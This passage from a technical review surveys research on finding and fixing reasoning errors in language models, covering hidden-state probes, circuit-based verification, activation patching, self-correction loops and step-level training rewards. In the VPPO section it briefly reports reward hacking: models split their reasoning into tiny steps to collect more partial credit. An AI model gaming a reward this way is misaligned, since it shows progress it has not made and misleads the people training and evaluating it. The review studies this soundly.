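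So the probes respond to something in the chain itself, at least in three models, but difficulty probably accounts for much of the 0.95. The control also doesn't show what the signal at the first step means, because it compares whole chains.

Another test is whether the probe can choose among several solutions to the same problem, since the problem's difficulty is the same for all of them. When the probe chose among 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, it picked a right answer for 62% of the problems, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did slightly worse than a random choice. Yuan and colleagues count this among their failed attempts to use the signal for repair, but the results are also consistent with the probe mostly measuring how hard the problem is.

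Subhnil and colleagues used statistical controls on a much larger sample, 144,000 chains from each of two thinking models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Their probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 simple text features, such as how often the chain backtracks, reached 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, so the hidden states added three or four points, less than the five-point margin they had set in advance. After they removed the effects of chain length, problem difficulty, problem source and the form of the answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen3-4B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B.

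### Probes trained on step labels

Probes do better at judging individual steps when they learn from step labels. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained networks of under 10 million parameters on about 32,000 chains. A judge model that saw the reference answer labeled the steps. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 in one version and the model that had written the chains in the other.

The test measured the area under the precision–recall curve for finding wrong steps. Random guessing scores roughly the fraction of steps that are wrong. On reasoning chains by Qwen3-8B, the best probe averaged 0.498 in mathematics, close to the 0.514 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has about 750 times as many parameters. On planning and general knowledge, which were absent from both training sets, the probe scored 0.667 and the larger model 0.595. DeepSeek-R1 labeled the test steps, and its labels matched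 human labels on 95% of a PRM800K sample and about 90% of steps from other datasets. The best probe was trained on Qwen3-8B's labels of its own chains, so its higher score on planning and general knowledge doesn't come from imitating DeepSeek-R1's judgments.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, average the hidden states within each step and treat an unusually large or abrupt change in this average between steps as a sign of the first error. Their "teacher" measures each change relative to the correct steps in the same chain. This requires that chain's step labels, so the teacher can show that a signal exists but can't serve as a detector.

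Alvarez and Baheri therefore trained a "student" to reproduce the teacher's scores from hidden states alone. On the kinds of data it was trained on, the student outperformed the other detectors they tested, but its performance collapsed on other models and datasets. They prove that their approach finds the first error if that error causes a larger move than any correct step before it, but the student's failure suggests that it can't reliably recognize such moves on unfamiliar data.

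### The step after which a chain cannot recover

Subhnil and colleagues look for a different step, the one after which the model can no longer reach the right answer. They estimate the chance of success from each prefix with rollouts. Because this chance can fall and rise again, they define the best reachable value after step t as the highest chance at that step or any later one:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_t+1, …, V_T).

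Suppose that a chain's success rate is 0.50 from the question alone, then 0.38, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0 after each of its five steps. The rate falls to zero after step 2 but recovers after step 3, so the unrecoverable step is step 4, the first at which V* is 0.1 or lower. As with other labels based on rollouts, this label does not necessarily mean that the step is false.

This definition divides chains with wrong answers into three groups. In a *capability gap*, V* is at or below 0.1 from the start. In a *near miss*, it stays above 0.1 to the end. The remaining chains become unrecoverable partway through. For Qwen3-8B, about 53% of the wrong chains were capability gaps, 9% were near misses and 38% were in the third group. The capability-gap share may be too high, because each rollout could use only 4,096 tokens while the original chains could use about 16,000. Some rollouts may have run out of tokens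 on problems the model could solve.

The probe trained on outcome labels missed many of these failures. With Qwen3-8B, it predicted at least a 50% chance of a right answer for 80% of the capability gaps, 81% of the chains that became unrecoverable partway, and 47% of the near misses. These rates are compatible with an AUROC of 0.81 because only 17% of all chains were wrong, so the predicted chance of success rarely fell below 50%.

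A high score is therefore a poor reason to trust a chain, but the pattern doesn't necessarily come from the hidden states. A second probe, trained partly on rollout success rates and applied to the same hidden states, tended to score near misses higher than chains that became unrecoverable, the reverse of the first probe's order. The two probes differed in several ways besides their labels, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain.

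Subhnil and colleagues compared probes trained on three kinds of label to locate the unrecoverable step. They also tried a rule that doesn't use the hidden states and always picks a step at the same relative position. For example, a rule set to 75% of the way through picks step 15 in a 21-step chain. The table shows how often each method came within two steps of the unrecoverable step for Qwen3-4B.

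| Training label | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| The unrecoverable step itself | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Rollout success rates | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Outcome labels | 30.4% | 48.1% |

The first row covers 2,289 chains, and the other two cover 205 to 242 per run. No single probe beat the length rule in any run. An average of five probes trained on the unrecoverable step beat it by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training settings. For Qwen3-8B, the only probe tested was the one trained on rollout success rates, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the length rule.

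Two problems may have reduced the probes' performance. Because of a padding error, about half of the readings meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy, since they depend on a few rollouts at every second step. Of 815 chains, 84 fell into different groups depending on which of two sets of rollouts was used. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more.

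A search that used the rollouts directly came within two steps of the right answer for 80% of the chains, after checking 6.6 prefixes per chain. However, its score isn't comparable with the probes' scores, because the search used the same success rates that had defined the right answers.

### Verifying a step from its computation

A linear probe can signal an error without showing what went wrong in the computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, developed a method at Meta called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) to look for the cause. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

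1. They replace one component of every layer, the feed-forward network, with a *transcoder*. This is a network trained to produce nearly the same output through 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for each token. Some features have a recognizable meaning, such as multiplication.
2. At the last token of a step, a program builds an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. Its edges show how strongly each node contributes to another.
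3. The program keeps the most influential part of the graph and summarizes it in a list of statistics, including the number of active features, how strongly they are active and how densely they are connected.
4. A classifier predicts from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues used GSM8K and also generated Boolean expressions, such as "(True or False) and True", and arithmetic expressions. They discarded every step after the first error. The table compares CRV with the best of ten simpler methods and with a linear probe.

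| AUROC | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best simpler method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The linear probe did surprisingly badly. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, it did best on the embedding layer, which only looks up each token, before the model has done any reasoning. That suggests the probe found almost nothing to learn from, perhaps because errors were so rare. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so the test set had about 50 errors.

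A good AUROC is also less useful when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps at the dataset's 1.2% error rate, it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, the AUROC fell to 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.69 on Boolean logic but stayed at 0.70 on the word problems in GSM8K. On word problems, CRV may therefore mostly detect situations in which the model is likely to make a mistake, much as an early probe may detect that a problem is hard.

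The signs of an error differ between tasks. Each row of the next table shows a classifier's AUROC on all three tasks.

| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Some skill carries over between Boolean logic and arithmetic, but very little carries over between either of them and GSM8K. Training on all three tasks works nearly as well as training on the task being tested, except on Boolean logic. Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. When Yuan and colleagues applied their MATH probes to science questions, the AUROC was about 0.55.

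Subhnil and colleagues also used transcoder features to distinguish problems with a capability gap from those where the reasoning chain became unrecoverable partway through. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier based on these features had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for one based on hidden states and 0.67 for the best method that used neither.

### Does changing the activations repair the reasoning?

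Yuan and colleagues argue that the error signal can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. To test whether a signal causes errors, researchers change the model's activations and see whether its answer changes.

Zhao and colleagues report correcting two errors by changing the activation of a feature. In the first, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 is 14, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and ended with 105. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the second, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41, which is correct.

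These cases show that the features influence which operation the model performs, but not that the graph statistics used by the classifier cause errors in general. In the first case, only an addition and a multiplication remained, so blocking multiplication left addition as almost the only option. A person also had to work out what was wrong before choosing which feature to change. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

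Yuan and colleagues tried to use the probe's own direction, the weight list w scaled to length 1 and written ŵ. During generation, they changed each hidden state to

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ.

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the hidden state that lies along ŵ, and larger values reverse it. Accuracy rose by at most four points, and with α = 8, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 53% to 47%.

They also *patched* activations, which means copying hidden states from one run into another. For problems that a model sometimes solved, they inserted hidden states from a correct reasoning chain into a new attempt. This lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two sets of hidden states lowered it to zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, full replacement had no effect and the blend lowered accuracy from 33% to 7%. Subtracting the error direction instead raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages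 fit a sample of 15 problems, which would make this gain two more correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The failures show that these edits are poor ways to repair reasoning, but an incoherent answer is weak evidence about what causes errors. A hidden state also represents the words written so far, so inserting one from a different chain can disrupt the text even if it carries the right information.

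Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had much more success with a gentler kind of patching in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They took one hidden state from a model's chain of thought on a GSM8K problem and inserted it at the end of a prompt that asked the same model for only the answer. Without the patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of these prompts correctly. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 where the original chain had failed.

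The 99.5% comes from a very broad search. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried patching every token in about half of the layers, so a chain of 150 tokens gives 2,400 attempts, and only one has to work. When they replaced the successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 21% still worked.

Many patches may also work by restarting the reasoning. Patches that led the model to write out a full chain succeeded 63% of the time, against 11% for those that produced only an answer. Patching the best single position, early in the chain, recovered 80% of the problems when the model had room to write, close to the 85% it solves with an ordinary chain. A hidden state can therefore change the outcome without containing the solution. Choosing the right patch from thousands would also require already knowing the answer.

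### Cost and access

All these methods need access to a model's internal activations, and patching or replacing parts of the network also requires control over how the model runs. In practice, that means having the model's weights, so outsiders can use these methods on open models such as Qwen and Llama, but not on a model they can reach only through a company's chat service. A judge model or PRM needs only the text, so it can check reasoning chains from any source.

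Someone who has a model's weights can train and run a probe with very little computation or money. The model already computes the hidden states while writing the chain, and a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the hidden state. Ni and colleagues spent $200 on labels and four hours on one processor to train theirs. But every model needs its own probe, because the numbers in a hidden state mean different things in different models.

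Zhao and colleagues estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than simpler methods. They used 32 high-end graphics processors to train the transcoders, and CRV must build a separate attribution graph for each step it checks. They recommend using CRV to study why a model fails, not for routine checking.

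## Correcting the steps found wrong

A checker can reject the step "The ducks lay 17 eggs" without supplying the right number, so the mistake remains in later steps. To correct its own reasoning, a model has to decide whether a chain is wrong, find the error and write something better. These are separate skills, and weakness in any one of them can leave the answer worse than before.

### Finding without fixing, and fixing without finding

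In early self-correction methods, a model criticized its answer and then wrote a new one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that this often lowered accuracy when the model had no outside information about whether its answer was right. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues attribute such failures largely to models' poor judgment of which answers need changing.

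*Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes experiments that tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. The test set, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks, and 85% of the chains end in a wrong answer. People marked the first mistake in each chain for four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked it for the fifth, which involves closing brackets. Although the mistakes were simple and unambiguous, the best GPT model located them with only 52.9% accuracy.

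The repair test gave the model the location from the dataset and then took three steps:

1. The model rewrites the faulty step eight times, with a high sampling temperature so that the versions vary.
2. A program picks a version that differs from the original.
3. The model continues from there at temperature 0, which makes it choose the likeliest text.

Restarting at the wrong step fixed more answers than it broke. Restarting at a random step fixed fewer and broke more. The models could therefore often repair an error that they couldn't find. Samanta and colleagues consider this unsurprising because continuing from a correct prefix takes the same ability as writing the chain in the first place.

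Models have since become much better at finding errors. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, gpt-oss-120b identified the exact step in 76% of faulty chains, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 52.9%. Tyen also reports early evidence that training may help. A small model trained to find mistakes in four of the tasks generally did better on the fifth than a much larger model that was only prompted. The harder problems now are deciding when to leave an answer unchanged and finding a better step when the model lacks the right idea.

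### When repair raises accuracy

Suppose that a share a of the chains have right answers. A checker flags a share d of the wrong chains and a share f of the right ones. The repair then fixes a share r of the flagged wrong chains and breaks a share b of the flagged right ones. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a)dr − afb.

The table uses invented values, with d = 0.8, r = 0.3 and b = 0.4 throughout.

| Right at the start | Right chains flagged | Fixed, points | Broken, points | Change in accuracy |
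|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 7.2 | 5.6 | +1.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 7.2 | 8.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 20% | 2.4 | 7.2 | −4.8 |

In the first row, a checker that catches four out of five errors improves accuracy by less than two points. Raising the false alarm rate by ten points turns that gain into a loss. The third row shows that the same checker and repair can lower a better model's accuracy, because fewer of its answers need fixing and more correct answers are at risk of being changed to wrong ones.

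Repair helps only if dr/(fb) is greater than a/(1 − a). In the first row, the left side is 0.24/0.08, or 3, so this combination helps models that start below 75% accuracy and harms those that start above it. The right side grows with a, so more accurate models need a better correction system to avoid being harmed.

The calculation counts only final answers, so repairing a false step produces no measured change if the answer was already right, even though the repair helps anyone who reads the chain.

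### Four ways to change a chain

*Negating the step* takes the least computation of the repairs, since a program can do it without generating any reasoning. It works for statements that are either true or false, such as "Fae is not a carnivore", but not for numbers. The exact negation can also be too weak for a proof. In an example from Kim and colleagues, "every impus is temperate" becomes "not every impus is temperate", which still allows some impuses to be temperate. A proof usually needs the stronger rule that no impus is temperate.

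*Attaching labels and regenerating* keeps the wrong step in the prompt, marks it "false", and has the model regenerate the later reasoning. This works for any kind of statement, and the model can still use the sound parts of the old chain. But the model has to work out the correction itself, with the wrong version still in the prompt.

*Cutting and resampling* deletes the first wrong step and everything after it, then has the model continue from the remaining prefix. This removes the mistake from the model's context if the cut is early enough, and cutting too early only discards some correct steps. In StepCo (Stepwise Correction), a 2024 method, a process reward model looks for a step that is probably wrong, the language model revises the solution from there, and the two stages repeat.

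*Inserting a replacement* means also supplying a new step where the reasoning was cut, such as "The ducks lay 16 eggs". The model then continues from that step. Writing the replacement may be as hard as solving the problem.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the last two repairs on 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. The same model used a reference solution to locate the first error in a failed solution, and then continued from several starting points.

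| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Steps before the error, plus the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Steps before the error, plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Steps before the error, plus a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

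With the 32 continuations per problem that the paper gives, solving 40 problems would require a success rate of at least 0.37%, so the reported rates probably average over more attempts. The replacement written with the reference solution is far ahead in both columns.

Cutting the reasoning off at the error and sampling a new continuation worked no better than starting again, and keeping or removing the wrong step made little difference. Presumably the model had no good alternative to that step, so sampling again produced more failures. A replacement step helped most when the model could take the idea from the reference solution, so this repair is useful in training, where solutions are available, but not for unsolved problems.

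### Repairs guided by AVI

Kim and colleagues used Amortized Veracity Inference (AVI), the checker trained on labels from Veracity Search, to guide two of these repairs. The first test used corrupted PrOntoQA chains. A program negated every step that AVI labelled false, and the model answered the question from the resulting chain. They repeated the test with labels from a prompted judge for comparison. The table shows the share of correct answers on 100 problems for each length.

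| Chain | Qwen3-4B: 3, 4 and 5 hops | Qwen3-8B: 3, 4 and 5 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.60, 0.52, 0.59 | 0.54, 0.65, 0.52 |
| Corrected with prompted labels | 0.54, 0.60, 0.48 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.46 |
| Corrected with AVI | 0.68, 0.72, 0.77 | 0.87, 0.85, 0.81 |

AVI raised accuracy by 8 to 20 points for the smaller model and by 20 to 33 points for the larger one. (The paper's text gives smaller gains than its table.) The prompted labels lowered accuracy on average.

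These gains come partly from how the test was constructed. The researchers made each error by negating a true statement, so negating it again restores the true statement. The last step of a PrOntoQA chain also states the conclusion. A model that copied that step would score about 0.5 on the corrupted chains, close to the uncorrected scores in the table. Once the last step is labeled correctly, the repaired chain contains the answer.

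Kim and colleagues then tried correcting chains that Qwen3-4B had written itself, using 1,000 questions from each dataset. On PrOntoQA they again negated the rejected steps. On CommonsenseQA they used the step labels as feedback for one round of Self-Refine, a method that alternates between feedback and rewriting.

| Accuracy | PrOntoQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original chains | 0.712 | 0.741 |
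| Repaired with prompted labels | 0.697 | 0.749 |
| Repaired with AVI | 0.730 | 0.756 |

AVI gained 1.8 points on PrOntoQA and 1.5 on CommonsenseQA. Each net gain equals about 6% of the questions the model had got wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that AVI's gain on CommonsenseQA is almost twice that of the prompted labels, but the difference is seven questions in 1,000.

One proposed explanation for the small gains is that the model's reasoning limits them. Verification may be easier than generation, so a model can receive good labels and still fail to write a correct step. This fits the CommonsenseQA result, where the model has to produce new reasoning, but it can't fully explain the PrOntoQA result, because a program made the correction there.

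Negating a natural error on PrOntoQA may not produce the statement that the proof needs. Suppose a model has to show that Fae is a carnivore, but instead concludes that she is a mammal and then that she is cold-blooded. Negating the last claim makes it true but doesn't bring the proof any closer to showing that she is a carnivore. If every step is true but the steps don't lead toward the conclusion, there is no false claim to negate.

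False alarms can also do more harm on these chains than on chains in which half the statements were false, because about 71% of the original answers were already right. Kim and colleagues don't report AVI's false-alarm rate on these chains, which would show how much this matters.

Finally, many steps may have little influence on the answer, so correcting them may often do little good. In a separate test, the prompted judge mislabelled about a quarter of the steps in such chains, even with the reference answer in its prompt. Yet negating the steps it judged wrong lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, which suggests that wrongly changing a step may often do little harm.

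### Thought-ICS, when the model knows its answer is wrong

Samanta and colleagues study cutting and resampling in more detail. Their method, Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts (Thought-ICS), has the model write one step at a time, with each step in its own paragraph. When an answer needs correcting, the model receives its steps as a numbered list and returns the number of the first wrong one. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining steps. This can repeat up to ten times.

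One study tested eight models on 540 problems from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. In the first set of runs, a program compared each answer with the reference answer. It flagged wrong answers to the model without showing where the error was, and stopped as soon as the answer was right.

In the comparison method, Token-ICS, the model started from the same solutions but had to quote the faulty passage word for word. The table shows accuracy over all 540 problems, calculated from the results for each benchmark. The last column is the share of Token-ICS attempts in which the program couldn't use the quotation, usually because it didn't match the text.

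| Model | First answer | Majority vote of 10 | Token-ICS | Thought-ICS | Unusable quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 28% | 41% | 45% | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 8B | 32% | 48% | 56% | 63% | 19% |
| Llama 70B | 62% | 68% | 76% | 77% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 56% | 54% | 65% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 61% | 73% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61% | 66% | 75% | 76% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58% | 64% | 75% | 80% | 31% |
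| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | 70% | 80% | 83% | 21% |

Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points. The paper's abstract, from February 2026, gives 20 to 40, but the later full results are lower. Samanta and colleagues conclude that dividing the reasoning into steps lets models locate their own errors. However, the table suggests that much of the advantage over Token-ICS arises because models can return a number more easily than an exact quotation. The advantage is 10 to 12 points for the two models that failed to quote about half the time, and under two points for Llama 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, which rarely failed.

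Numbered steps also helped some models find errors earlier. On solutions where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters placed the error too late in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% without. Three Claude models supplied the reference locations, and all three agreed on 68% of the solutions.

When a model locates an error later than it occurred, the faulty step can remain in the new attempt. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B tried to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. It used a faulty projection method in step 3 and got a wrong answer of about 3.65. It then located the error in step 4, so its new attempt kept the faulty method and gave about 6.40. After feedback that this answer was also wrong, it located the error in step 3, switched to a valid formula and got the correct distance, 7.

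In the paper's first set of results, attempts that restarted before the true error succeeded two to four times as often as those that kept the error. Some of that difference may come from easier problems, since a model is more likely to find its mistake on a problem it can nearly solve.

These runs can't show how much the location contributes overall, because the model also stops retrying once its answer matches the reference answer. With ten retries, it has up to 11 chances to be right. The majority vote had almost as many samples but didn't use the reference answer. The paper doesn't include a fairer comparison, in which the model could start again from scratch up to ten times and stop by the same rule.

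A model that is told its answer is wrong and tries again can reach the right answer by guessing, most easily on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would succeed within 11 attempts 96% of the time. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, average accuracy rose from 36% to 69%. On the competition problems of AIME, where guessing is nearly useless, it rose from 24% to 41%. The AIME gain is better evidence than the GPQA gain that the models corrected their reasoning.

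### Thought-ICS, when the model judges for itself

Outside a test, nobody tells the model that its answer is wrong. When Samanta and colleagues had the models judge whether an answer was wrong, the basic version of Thought-ICS fixed 6.2% of the wrong answers and broke 10.9% of the right ones. At those rates, correction raises accuracy only if fewer than 36% of the answers start out right.

They tried to improve the decision about when to correct by sampling nine verdicts at a time. When a single "wrong" verdict was enough to trigger a correction, the method made 21.4% of the right answers wrong and fixed 8.1% of the wrong ones. When all nine verdicts had to be "wrong", those figures fell to 6.0% and 3.5%. Under the first rule, correction raises overall accuracy only if fewer than 27% of the answers were right to begin with, and the stricter rule raises that threshold only to 37%.

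How a run ended was much more informative.

| Reason for stopping | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejects the answer but can't find a wrong step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The attempts run out | 77.4% | 5.4% |

When a model rejects an answer but finds no error in it, the rejection is probably a false alarm. Samanta and colleagues therefore reverted to the original answer in the second and third cases, and this was enough to make the average effect positive.

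A later version, Thought-ICS-F, uses a different check. The model writes up to five questions about its solution, answers each without seeing the solution, and compares the results. The text of the check then goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The table shows how well each model judged its first answers and the final change in accuracy.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers accepted | Change in accuracy, points |
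|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 76% | −0.4 |
| Llama 8B | 76% | 68% | +1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 43% | 93% | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 90% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52% | 90% | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 92% | +3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79% | 91% | +15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 96% | +22.2 |

The six Llama and Qwen models gained 1.8 points on average, a small fraction of what they gained when a program identified the wrong answers. Only the gpt-oss models improved a lot, and they were also the best at judging their own answers.

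Their gains may have little to do with locating errors. These models normally think at length before they answer, but Samanta and colleagues made them skip that stage so that all the reasoning would be visible. The first solutions of gpt-oss-120b averaged only 527 tokens, while its checks used about 10,200 tokens per problem. The check may have given the model room to solve the problem properly. Two other results support this explanation. The model's gain fell from 22.2 points to 12.0 when the text of the check was left out of the next prompt. Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole solution without locating a step, raised the model's AIME accuracy from 28% to 78%, close to the 83% it reached with Thought-ICS-F.

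Over all six benchmarks, Thought-ICS-F was clearly better than Self-Refine for only two of the eight models, Llama 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, by 3.7 points each. For the other six, the difference could be due to chance.

### Training on located errors

A model can also learn from a located error to make that mistake less often. Training has an advantage over live correction because the reference answer is available, so nobody has to guess which solutions failed.

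The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the final answers of several solutions to the same problem. GRPO rewards or penalizes every step in a solution equally, so when the answer is wrong, it also penalizes the sound steps before the mistake. The model learns nothing from a group with only wrong answers.

Three methods from 2026 treat a solution's steps differently depending on where the first error occurs. All three look for errors only in solutions with wrong answers, so they do nothing about wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

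**Learning a replacement step.** Intervention Training (InT), by Yang and colleagues, turns the replacement steps described earlier into training data. It starts from about 4,500 problems that the model almost never solves. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes one step to replace it. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer or from which all 32 continuations fail, which leaves 1,076 problems.

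The model then trains on the original steps before the error, followed by the replacement, before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. Including the rest of the successful solution made the results worse. In one comparison, the model later solved 111 of 235 problems when trained on complete solutions, and about 200 when the training text ended at the replacement. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying whole solutions limits how much the model explores. Most replacements are under 200 tokens, in solutions of about 7,000, so the training text stays close to what the model would write anyway.

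On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so the replacement steps account for only about two of the 14 points, and the test has just 40 problems. The paper reports an average of 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, but these averages include scores on the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0, so using the located errors adds about three points rather than more than five.

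*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), a training method that gives partial credit for the steps before the first error. Among 3,000 failed solutions examined in the paper, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. VPPO uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to find the first step that scores below 0.8. A right answer earns 1. In a failed solution, the part before the error earns 0.5 and everything after it earns 0. Training then subtracts the group's average reward.

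Suppose a group has two solutions, both wrong, and the first 40% of each is sound. The sound part scores 0.5 and the rest scores 0, so each solution averages 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Subtracting this average gives the sound part +0.3 and the rest −0.2, whereas GRPO would give zero throughout. If one of the two solutions is right, the group's average is 0.6, and the sound part of the wrong solution gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This is still a penalty, though much milder than the −0.6 for the rest. For the strongest of their three models, Liu and colleagues replace such negative values with zero.

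The models learned to exploit the first version of the reward by splitting their reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first error and earned credit. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding credit from the last stretch of text before the first error, a stretch as long as the prompt.

| Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
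| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B without thinking | 42.9% | 44.8% |

The gains are small but consistent, and the step checker adds only about 10% to the running time. Two earlier methods that combine the step judgments into one reward for the whole solution mostly did worse than GRPO, which suggests that the benefit comes from applying the reward at the right place in the solution.

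Liu and colleagues also argue that failed solutions contain valuable beginnings. On eight of 30 AIME problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own sound prefixes. However, it had 32 further attempts from each prefix, which could total about 1,000 for a single problem. Yang and colleagues directly compared starting from a sound prefix with starting from the bare question on their harder problems, and found no advantage for the prefix.

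*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) builds the Thought-ICS cycle into training. In its method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, identifies the first wrong step in a failed solution, and writes a second group starting just before that step. The solutions in the second group share the same beginning, so any difference in their results must come from what follows. Training therefore changes only the probabilities of the new text. SRPO needs no reference solution or separate step checker.

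A theorem in the paper shows why the restarting point matters. A point in the reasoning is improvable if a better next step would raise the chance of success by at least a set amount, and p is the share of points that are improvable. Compared with random restarts, restarting only at improvable points reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and increases the guaranteed improvement per round by a factor of 1/p. If one point in ten is improvable, this requires a hundredth as many samples and guarantees ten times the improvement per round. The theorem assumes that improvable points can be recognized perfectly, and a model that identifies its own errors only roughly approximates this.

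SRPO did better than GRPO on a set of ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, strategy and common sense. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it learned two to three times as fast as both GRPO and a version that restarted at random steps. Restarts from before the true error led to a right answer nearly twice as often as restarts that left the error in place, so a model that locates its mistakes more accurately should learn more from them.
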